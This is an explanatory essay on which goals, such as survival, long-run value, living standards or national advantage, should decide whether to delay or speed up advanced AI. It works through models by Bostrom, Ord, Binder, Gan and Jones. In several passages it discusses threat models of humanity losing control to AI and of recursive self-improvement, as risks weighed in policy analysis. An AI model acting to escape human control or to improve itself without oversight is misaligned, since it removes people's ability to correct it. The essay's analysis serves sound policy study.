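# What goals should govern decisions to delay or accelerate advanced AI development

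## The decision and the goals it could serve

Companies and governments make decisions about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) when they act to speed up or delay the arrival of the most capable systems. Some people want these systems soon because they expect them to bring medicines and wealth. Others want them later, or never, because they fear that people could lose control of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the technology is, but very often they also want different things from the decision, and better estimates of the danger will not settle that difference.

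Most of the debate concerns two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary slightly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not define either term precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), because his argument does not depend on the exact boundaries.

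A delay is any choice that makes AGI or superintelligence arrive, or come into use, later than it otherwise would. A pause is narrower. It is a deliberate stop to some training or deployment, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would therefore count, even if it killed no one.

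### What can be slowed, and by whom

A developer or a government can hold an AI system back at three stages. During research, people look for better algorithms and training methods. During training, a company applies those methods to huge amounts of data, first in a long run called pretraining, then in shorter rounds that shape the model's behaviour. During deployment, people use the finished model, either inside the company or among the public.

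The stages overlap because a finished model can help with the research for its successor. A company that wants to slow research may therefore have to restrict its own use of a model it has already trained. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a small restriction of this kind at the end of November 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the limit of what AI can do) to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Bostrom divides the time differently, separating the period before AGI first becomes technically deployable from any deliberate wait between that moment and its release at scale. Someone could want to shorten the first period but extend the second.

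The effect of a delay also depends on which source of progress it slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse collected estimates, some of them informal, for the years up to early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after pretraining added perhaps another factor of three. Together, these gains were equivalent to computing power growing more than thirtyfold a year. If a government now froze the size of training runs and the other two trends continued, the gain would still be about ninefold a year. Those trends might well slow, since researchers need computers to test their ideas, but a limit on hardware alone would still allow a good deal of progress.

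Companies, states and groups of states can all make the decision, but their reach differs greatly. A company can act at once, though only on its own systems. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With rivals that close, a company could stop for a year without causing a delay in the sense defined above, unless its example or arguments led the others to slow down too.

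A state can bind every developer on its territory. Amodei has proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match. States acting together could bind more developers, and the British government wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern human control, openness about risks, independent expert checks and public benefit, and none of them limits speed. Agreement on speed may be much harder to get, and one expert told CNA, for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that it could prove more difficult than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

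Any of these actors can also speed up AI development. A company can move staff and computers into capabilities research, and a government can pay for data centres or remove rules that slow their construction.

### Why pace became a practical question

The decision whether to delay or accelerate AI development became pressing late in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Human researchers were still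 in charge of the research.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Governments worry about the next step, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers on 30 November that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he reported the view of Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. The institute believes, but is not certain, that capabilities could grow faster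 than people's ability to oversee and control them. By then the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had rejected the idea. The people who would have to carry out a delay were openly discussing one, so it is worth asking what goals it would serve.

### Goals, beliefs and means

Arguments about the pace of AI development usually mix together goals, beliefs and means. Goals are what the decision should bring about. Beliefs are factual claims about how likely a catastrophe is, how quickly safety work lowers that likelihood, and what AI would deliver if all went well. Means are the ways of slowing down, with their drawbacks and their chances of working.

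In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) combines goals and factual beliefs in a single sentence. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasible is a judgment about means, and it doesn't depend on whether a pause would be good. He gives several reasons for undesirable. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a goal (or stands in for one, such as the safety of democracies) joined to a belief that those states would carry on if others stopped. Another is that AI has great benefits, a belief that favours speed only for someone whose goals include those benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so a good part of his case rests on that belief.

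Beliefs about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe also need to be separated from beliefs about whether delay would help. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats. This is an expert's judgment, not an estimate based on a record of past launches, and it covers only extinction, so it isn't comparable to estimates that cover every kind of existential catastrophe. It also doesn't show whether waiting would help, which depends on how fast safety research is moving. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that current methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.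 That finding could be a reason to wait until the methods improve, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that a short wait would help much.

Beliefs about how well institutions cope with rapid change also affect what pace of AI development people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology and politics of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Someone who finds this persuasive may want slower AI development even if AI systems do exactly what their developers intend.

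An example shows why the separation is useful. Anna and Ben both think that launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that one more year of safety work would reduce the risk to 9.5%. They also agree that a successful launch would immediately end deaths from disease, ageing and other causes, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

Anna and Ben agree that waiting a year would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.5%, and that 62 million people would die in the meantime. Anna's goal is that as few as possible of the eight billion people now alive should die. An extra half a percentage point would save 40 million of them on average, which is fewer than the 62 million lost by waiting, so she would launch now. Ben's goal is that humanity should survive. He may grieve for the people who die during the year, but their deaths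 do not threaten the species, so he would wait unless something else is likely to destroy humanity in that time.

Clara has Anna's goal and accepts the 10%, but she thinks safety research moves faster, so that a year would lower the risk to 8%. Two percentage points come to 160 million lives, far more than 62 million, and Clara would wait. What divides her from Anna is a question of fact that research might answer. Between Anna and Ben there is no such question. (The sums are crude, of course: they treat the death of a child and of a ninety-year-old alike, and no real technology would end all those deaths overnight.)

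Real disputes usually mix differences in goals with differences in belief. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He and Amodei both want to avert catastrophe, but Häggström would stop the car, while Amodei would ease off the accelerator. Much of their disagreement is about how large the danger is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei on the same point, complaining that he asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. But Amodei also cares who builds AI first, so a better estimate of the danger would not necessarily persuade him to stop.

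### The candidate goals

At least nine goals appear in the debate, alone or in mixtures.

- Long-run value is the worth of everything that happens from now on, including lives that may begin only in the very distant future.
- Material welfare is people's standard of living: what they can consume and, in some versions, how long they live to enjoy it.
- The lives of people now alive, their length and their quality, can be a goal on their own, with no weight on anyone who does not yet exist.
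- A civilisation continued by AI is one in which artificial minds carry on what humans began, whether or not humans stay in charge or even stay in existence.
- Flourishing is how good the future is if the world avoids catastrophe, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.
- Survival means that humanity does not die out, and people who put it first will give up almost any benefit to protect it.
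- A good human future without superintelligence is one in which people go on running their own affairs, perhaps with the help of more limited AI, and nobody builds a system that far exceeds them.
- Public consent is a demand on how the decision comes about, namely that the people who would bear the risk have a real say in it.
- National advantage is a lead for one's own country, or for a group of allies, in a technology that could decide economic and military power.

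MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that the future is all or nothing, with a wonderful outcome assured if the world keeps control of its AI. Even with obedient AI, they point out, a small group could seize power, new weapons could spread, and societies could settle the rights of digital beings badly. If they are right, survival and flourishing are distinct goals, because humanity might survive and still lose much of what it could have had.

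National advantage is more often a means than a goal. Few people would want their country to be ahead if the lead brought neither security nor prosperity. But national advantage can still dominate a decision. The Associated Press describes winning the AI race against China as a top priority of the Trump administration, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the American proposals to slow down were called a "Cold War tactic" in China.

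The same goal can also be a reason both to build AI and to limit it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, gives human empowerment and control as the reason to keep building AI and also to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz shares the concern for human control, but in *Being Against Handoverism* he writes that the only plan he knows of that avoids both AI ending up in charge and some other outcome at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

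### Existing people and possible people

Several of these goals depend on an older ethical question about whose lives count. A couple with two children, deciding whether to have a third, might consider their sleep, their savings, and whether the older two would like a brother or sister. If the third child would have a happy life, is that happiness itself a reason to have the child?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. The happy life a third child would have is therefore no reason for the couple to have one, because nobody misses out if they decide against it. On an impersonal view, that happy life counts in favour of having the child, whoever that turns out to be, though the parents' exhaustion may outweigh it.

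The same distinction applies to humanity as to the family. If everyone died tomorrow, a person-affecting view would count only the loss to the roughly eight billion people alive today. An impersonal view would also count the lives of all the future generations who would now never exist. If there could have been very many of them, this second loss would be far larger than the first. Bostrom concludes that, for AI, individual mortality stands out from the person-affecting perspective and existential risk from the impersonal one. Anna, in the example above, was reasoning in a person-affecting way. Ben may have been thinking of the missing generations, though he could also value humanity's survival for other reasons, as people value the survival of a language.

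A person-affecting view could include people not yet born who will exist whatever anyone decides, such as a child due next month. But the timing of superintelligence would so change how people live, whom they meet and when they have children that hardly anyone born decades later would exist under both choices. In this debate, the view therefore mostly concerns the interests of people now alive. Bostrom adopts it in his 2026 paper and remarks that earlier work on the timing question had mostly taken an impersonal view.

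## The value of the whole future: Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and Ord's reply to the case for speed

Someone who values future lives as much as present ones has a reason to hurry that is separate from helping the sick or the old. Stars constantly give off energy that could support living beings, and it goes unused. Nick Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" begins with this thought and estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later rather than sooner. The paper concludes that safety justifies almost any delay, although the estimate at first looks like an overwhelming argument for faster technology. Much of the case for delaying AI still follows the same reasoning.

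### Ten trillion lives a second

The estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, with roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around an average star, or 10²³ people in total at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay means that 10²³ people never live. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 30 trillion lives. Bostrom cautiously puts the loss per second at over ten trillion.

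He also gives a much larger figure, which assumes that computers could run human minds. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. The loss would then be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

The lives lost in this calculation are lives that never begin, so the loss counts on an impersonal view but not on a person-affecting one. Bostrom also has to assume that these lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably give its people at least tolerable conditions. If most of the lives would instead be miserable, delay would be good because it would prevent suffering.

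If Bostrom is right, speeding up the settlement of space seems to be the overriding task for a utilitarian (someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it). Settling space even one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could.

### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because it leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space at all. Suppose the resources within reach would last a billion years and support the same number of people throughout. A delay of one year then wastes a billionth of them. An existential catastrophe wastes everything. (This step is open to dispute in the case of AI, since AI systems that destroyed humanity might use the same resources for a civilisation of their own, as *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects.)

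Reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point therefore saves, on average, 1% of a billion years' worth of resources, or 10 million years' worth. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom writes that this reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Whether a second is worth ten trillion lives or 10²⁹ doesn't affect the comparison, because the figure multiplies the loss from a delay and the loss from a catastrophe equally. The comparison depends only on how long the delay is relative to how long the resources last. The delays that people can realistically bring about last years or decades. By this reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one part in a billion, a far smaller reduction than the other goals in the debate would require.

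Bostrom sums up the result for utilitarians as a maxim, "Minimize existential risk!" He thinks it holds for many other people too. Someone who values noble character or deep relationships more than pleasure would reach the same conclusion, provided they add up value across people and don't discount it for coming later.

The 2003 paper also considers the view that only people already alive or certain to exist matter. On this view, extinction is bad because it would cut short the lives of the six billion people then alive, by an average of 40 years each. Bostrom compares such a disaster with poverty, hunger and disease, and says preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

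The balance changes if some people now alive might live to see space settled. Bostrom thinks even a sceptic should allow this a 1% chance, because forecasts about technology have been so unreliable. Those people could live for billions of years under wonderful conditions. Safety then matters more, because a catastrophe would destroy that prospect, but so does speed, because someone who dies of old age in 2050 loses it just as surely. A utilitarian of this kind would have to weigh the danger of dying in a catastrophe against the danger of dying before the technology comes. Bostrom returned to that trade-off in his 2026 paper.

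### What it is worth to bring progress forward

"Astronomical Waste" treats faster progress as good in itself, outweighed only by the risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that faster progress is good in itself. He argued this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a Forethought essay for a general audience, and set out the mathematics in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter for a book on longtermism, the moral outlook that takes humanity's vast future seriously.

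Ord draws humanity's future as a curve that plots value per year against time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Any lasting change alters the curve, and the value of the change is the new area minus the old one.

The usual economic case for faster progress is that it shifts the curve of quality of life over time to the left. If life keeps improving, reaching each point on the curve a year early seems to make every later year better. Ord objects that the curve must end somewhere, and that the value of shifting it depends on what happens at the end.

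In a simple hypothetical, humanity has only five years left. Life improves steadily, so those years are worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, and a sixth would be worth 60. The table shows what happens when all progress comes a year earlier or later.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 150 |
| Progress a year earlier, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | – | 200 |
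| Progress a year earlier, end a year earlier | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | – | 140 |
| Progress a year later, same end date | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 110 |
| Progress a year later, end a year later | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 160 |

Bringing progress forward always removes the first year, worth 10. If the end date is fixed, humanity gains a new year worth 60. If the end date moves forward too, humanity gains no new year, and the total falls. The Forethought essay compares this to an album that improves from track to track. Someone who skips an early song reaches the best ones sooner but hears one fewer good song.

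Faster progress would not change humanity's end date if the sun or an asteroid caused the end. Bostrom's wasted starlight fits this case, because the stars burn down regardless of what humanity does. Faster progress would bring the end sooner if humanity destroyed itself with a technology it was bound to reach eventually. Ord does not say which is more likely, and he insists that he is not calling progress bad. He objects that people who praise faster progress hardly ever ask what will end it.

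The case for speed can hold even if we have considerable doubt that humanity's end date is fixed. Suppose humanity's last years would be ten times as good as the present ones. Bringing progress forward by a year then loses one present year for certain, and may add a final year worth ten times as much. The expected gain exceeds the loss if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed.

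AI development fits neither case exactly. A pause in AI would not delay all progress by a year, since medicine, law and AI safety research would continue. Ord treats such changes separately, as differential progress, in which some fields advance faster than others. If speeding up everything were harmful but speeding up safety were helpful, speeding up everything except safety would be even worse. He suggests there may be a case for delaying technological progress while moral and institutional progress catches up.

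### Four ways to change a trajectory

Ord's chapter uses the same curve to compare four simple kinds of change. In the formulas below, T is how long humanity's future lasts, v₀ is the value of a year now, vₜ is the value of a year at the end, and v̄ is the average value of a year over the whole future.

- An advancement brings everything forward by a short time d, as in the table. It is worth about (vₜ − v₀)d with a fixed end date, and −v₀d if the end moves with it.
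- A speed-up makes all later progress faster by a factor g, for instance when humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. It is worth about (vₜ − v̄)(1 − 1/g)T with a fixed end date, and −v̄(1 − 1/g)T otherwise.
- A gain adds the same amount a to every future year, as saving a species from extinction might do. It is worth aT.
- An enhancement multiplies the value of every future year by a factor m. Better values could have this effect if humanity adopted them just before its values became permanently fixed. It is worth (m − 1)v̄T.

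The formula for an advancement does not contain T, so bringing progress forward by a year is worth no more if humanity lasts a billion years than if it lasts a million, unless life is also better by the end. The value of reducing a near-term existential risk does scale with T, because the reduction raises the chance that humanity gets its whole future. Raising the probability of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125, exactly as an enhancement of 1.25% would.

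In Ord's example, humanity would last a million years, as a typical species does, and bringing progress forward by a year would be worth roughly as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the small cut in risk would be much easier to achieve. Here he agrees with Bostrom, although he assumes a future much shorter than the lifetime of a galaxy.

Permanently speeding up progress is also harder than it looks. If somebody else would have made the same discovery ten years later, the discoverer has brought it forward by only ten years. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord doubts that any of its inventors permanently sped up history. Because the leading AI companies are so close together, the first developer to reach superintelligence will probably have brought it forward by only months. Extinction, unlike these advances, would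 have a permanent effect because nobody could later undo it.

### When the long-run goal favours speed

If humanity were perfectly safe while it waited, anyone who cares about the whole future should delay superintelligence for as long as safety research makes any progress at all. But a nuclear war or an engineered disease could end humanity's future first, and superintelligence might be able to prevent both.

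Damon Binder built a small model of this trade-off in 2021. He assumes that humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intended, humanity is safe for good and achieves its full potential. Otherwise, everyone dies. Until the launch, humanity faces a yearly risk b of extinction from other causes. The only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching the safe state.

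Write p for the probability that a system launched at a given date would be aligned, and S for the probability that humanity survives until that date. The overall chance of success is S × p. Waiting raises p, because safety research continues, but it lowers S by a proportion b each year. Waiting therefore helps as long as

(yearly increase in p) ÷ p > b,

and the best moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal. The increase has to be a proportion of p because a better chance of alignment is worth having only if humanity is still there to use it.

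Ben, from the example in the previous section, expected one more year of safety work to raise the probability of a successful launch from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional rise of about 0.56%. On Binder's rule, which doesn't depend on how many stars there are, Ben should wait if the yearly risk from everything else is below 0.56% and launch if it is higher.

Binder assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year and that other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. On these assumptions, humanity should wait to launch until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. The general formula for this threshold is b/(b + k), where b is the yearly extinction risk from other causes and k is the yearly rate at which the launch risk falls.

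If the launch risk is 10% today, it takes 23 years to reach that point. Humanity has a 90% chance of reaching the safe state if it launches now, 95.4% if it launches after ten years, and 96.7% if it launches after 23 years. If it waits 50 years, the chance falls back to 95.1%, because by then safety work has almost no launch risk left to remove and the other dangers have accumulated.

The result depends heavily on the background risk. The table keeps a launch risk of 10% today that falls by 10% a year. Its first row uses only natural dangers, for which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) quotes an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

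| Yearly risk from other causes | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | about 90 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| 1% | 9% | about 1 year |

Supervolcanoes and asteroids are no reason to hurry, so the long-run case for launching soon has to rest on dangers that people create and on the belief that superintelligence would remove them. Nobody has measured the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war or engineered disease, and most wars, even terrible ones, would leave survivors. Binder calls any quantitative estimate very speculative, but he was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational to accept.

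He also worries about who will make the decision. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war may think it faces a much higher yearly risk than humanity as a whole does. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, it will launch advanced AI once the risk from launching falls to 9%, though humanity would do better to wait until it falls to 1%. A new safety technique could then be harmful. If it cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once and expose everyone else to the 8% risk.

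Competition can have a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare rivals racing to build AGI with a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and has no competitors. In the model, the rivals who worry most about existential risk and distrust the others' safety measures have the strongest incentive to race. Two governments could both want a long human future and still launch AGI earlier than either thinks wise.

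### Does faster growth shorten the dangerous period?

Binder's model concerns a single technology. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general case for speed, in which the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is. Suppose civilisation must pass through a stage where it has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year. The total risk is about 9.5% if the stage lasts ten years and 4.9% if it lasts five. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls an earlier form of this argument counter-intuitive, because faster growth can raise the danger in each year and still leave fewer years of danger.

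The argument works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe would be certain in the long run at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why it might fall. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Halting technology at today's level would not solve the problem, because the world would face today's nuclear weapons for ever. In the 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

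But Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their simplest result holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. If some protection improves with time rather than with technology, such as through slow changes in law or international trust, faster technology can outpace it. In one of their examples, speeding up technology alone lowers the chance of long-term survival to zero.

The other limit concerns dangers that come from taking a new step rather than from time spent at a given level of technology. They mention the comparison with Russian roulette. If every new technology means one pull of the trigger, pulling faster does not change the number of pulls. Launching superintelligence looks very much like such a step, except that careful preparation might remove some bullets. A general case for growth therefore gives little support to a quick launch, although it does count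 against halting technology altogether.

### Tiny probabilities and long futures

Bostrom's arithmetic leads to conclusions that many people find absurd. It implies that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by two parts in a billion, even if launching a year earlier might have saved 62 million lives. Philosophers call the general puzzle Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an enormous reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today, and however unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can always make the reward large enough to justify the gamble.

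One reply is that the probabilities in the AI case are not tiny. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared AGI with various categories of past events and got starting estimates of 5% to 60% that AGI would take control of the resources humans now control. He concluded that the risk "is not a case of Pascal's mugging", though he calls his work a rough, non-academic exercise. His estimates are also for loss of control over resources, which is not the same as extinction.

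The reduction in risk from a delay, however, has to be more than tiny. A group of governments able to slow down the whole field might reduce the risk by half a percentage point, which ordinary reasoning is enough to take seriously. A single employee or donor may change the odds by one in a billion or less. The objection is strong against Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the probability is decisive, but much weaker against a government that expects a measurable reduction.

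People who doubt the arguments for AI risk will find this less convincing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the main arguments for that risk are weak, the case for prioritizing the distant future is weaker too, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

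The 10-million-year figure also assumes that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it survives the arrival of superintelligence. If a 0.1% annual risk of extinction continued forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and one more percentage point of survival probability would be worth ten years of delay instead of ten million. With a permanent risk of 1% a year, it would be worth one year.

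So the argument depends on the idea that we live in a brief "time of perils" that will be followed by safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted this idea without a strong defence, and they offer their own model as one. Binder's model assumes that aligned superintelligence will provide the safety.

A discount rate has the same mathematical effect as a permanent risk. If a benefit next year counts 1% less than the same benefit this year, the entire future is worth only about a hundred present years, and a one-percentage-point higher chance of survival is again worth one year of delay. Ord accepts discounting for money, since a later dollar usually goes to a richer person, but he rejects it for well-being. Researchers find that people are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others, such as their own children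 or later generations, and Ord sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live.

### Whether value adds up

Bostrom and Ord both add the value of one period to the value of the next. Within that limit, Ord's framework is compatible with a range of views. It works if we add up all well-being, if each additional person alive at a given time matters a little less than the one before, or if we take the average well-being in each year and add the averages together.

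The framework does not work for someone who cares about the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. On that view, a trillion more people exactly as happy as those before them would add no value, so extinction would be a loss only if later generations were going to be happier than earlier ones. The framework also excludes views on which additional people add less value as the total number who ever live grows.

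A defender of the long-run goal can answer, as Bostrom does, that only part of what matters has to keep increasing with the amount of happy life. Someone might value diversity, which hardly increases after the first few billion planets, and still think that a million years of happy life are better than a thousand. If they give real weight to how long happy life lasts, a future of billions of years will have very large value for them. This argument will not persuade people who hold a strict person-affecting view.

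Ord also notes that his framework measures only value and leaves out personal freedoms and rules that nobody may break. Even if a launch at 1% risk maximised the value of the future, someone could still object that no company has the right to impose that risk.

### Whether delay buys safety

The long-run case for delay depends almost entirely on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Binder assumes that the probability of alignment rises with time. If it does not, waiting only exposes humanity to other risks for longer. Bostrom (2026) warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

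*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) starts from this uncertainty. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model that extends Binder's condition. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger builds up every month that a capable system is in use, and part comes from each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so by itself it increases the total danger. A pause stops the advances, but existing systems remain in use. In both cases, people gain only if they use the extra time to learn how to make later systems safer.

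Gan then considers a government that wants to cap the monthly risk without letting its leading company fall more than a year behind schedule, in case a rival overtakes it. In his scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay. The plan can therefore work only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

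The most effective schedule he examines begins with safety research alone, after which the company carries out the development it originally planned. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts development a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use much of the rest to continue safety research. A version of this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

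Those percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements, and the 75% comes from its worked example. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If it removes too little, the government in his model must break one of its two promises, either by accepting a higher monthly risk or by letting development fall more than a year behind.

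## Living standards against extinction: Jones's economic model

Economists usually judge a policy by its effect on people's standard of living. If that is the goal, delay does far more harm than in Bostrom's or Binder's calculations, because people stay poorer every year they wait for advanced AI. In his 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

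Jones imagines a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally. The planner can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow much faster, but every year of use carries the same small risk of killing everyone. The planner chooses only how long to run it.

### When to switch the AI off

Consumption is the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year, which Jones puts at about $40,000 for the average American. Utility is a number for how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Economists normally assume that each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before, which they call diminishing marginal utility. Jones illustrates this in slides from 2025 by saying that we "do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone".

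The planner also needs to know what a year of life is worth. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person.

Suppose the AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption for each year it runs, at a 1% risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is equivalent to 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the planner keeps it running. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, because there is more in it to enjoy and an extra dollar adds less. The expected loss therefore rises until it equals the gain, and the planner then switches the AI off.

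In symbols, let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and c consumption. If u(c) is utility and u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar, the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, is v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)). The planner should stop when

v(c) = g ÷ δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, this happens when a year of life is worth ten times consumption. The rule does not depend on population size or the discount rate, because Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever. More people or more years would therefore increase the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

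### Why the shape of utility matters so much

To calculate how long it takes for a year of life to become worth ten times consumption, Jones has to specify how quickly marginal utility falls, which he does with a single number, the curvature γ. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the table, c = 1 is today's average American consumption, and Jones sets each utility function so that a year of life is worth six times consumption at that level.

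| Curvature | Utility | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the stop | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, ln c has to rise from 0 to 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With a curvature of 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes four and a half years at the same growth rate.

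The gap is so large because utility has a ceiling when the curvature is above 1. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and could never be worth more than 7, however much people consume. A 40-year run would bring people almost to that ceiling, but with a 67% chance of survival it would be worth only about 4.7 units on average, less than the 6 they already have. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so the same run would raise utility from 6 to 10, which averages about 6.7 after accounting for the risk and is still more than 6.

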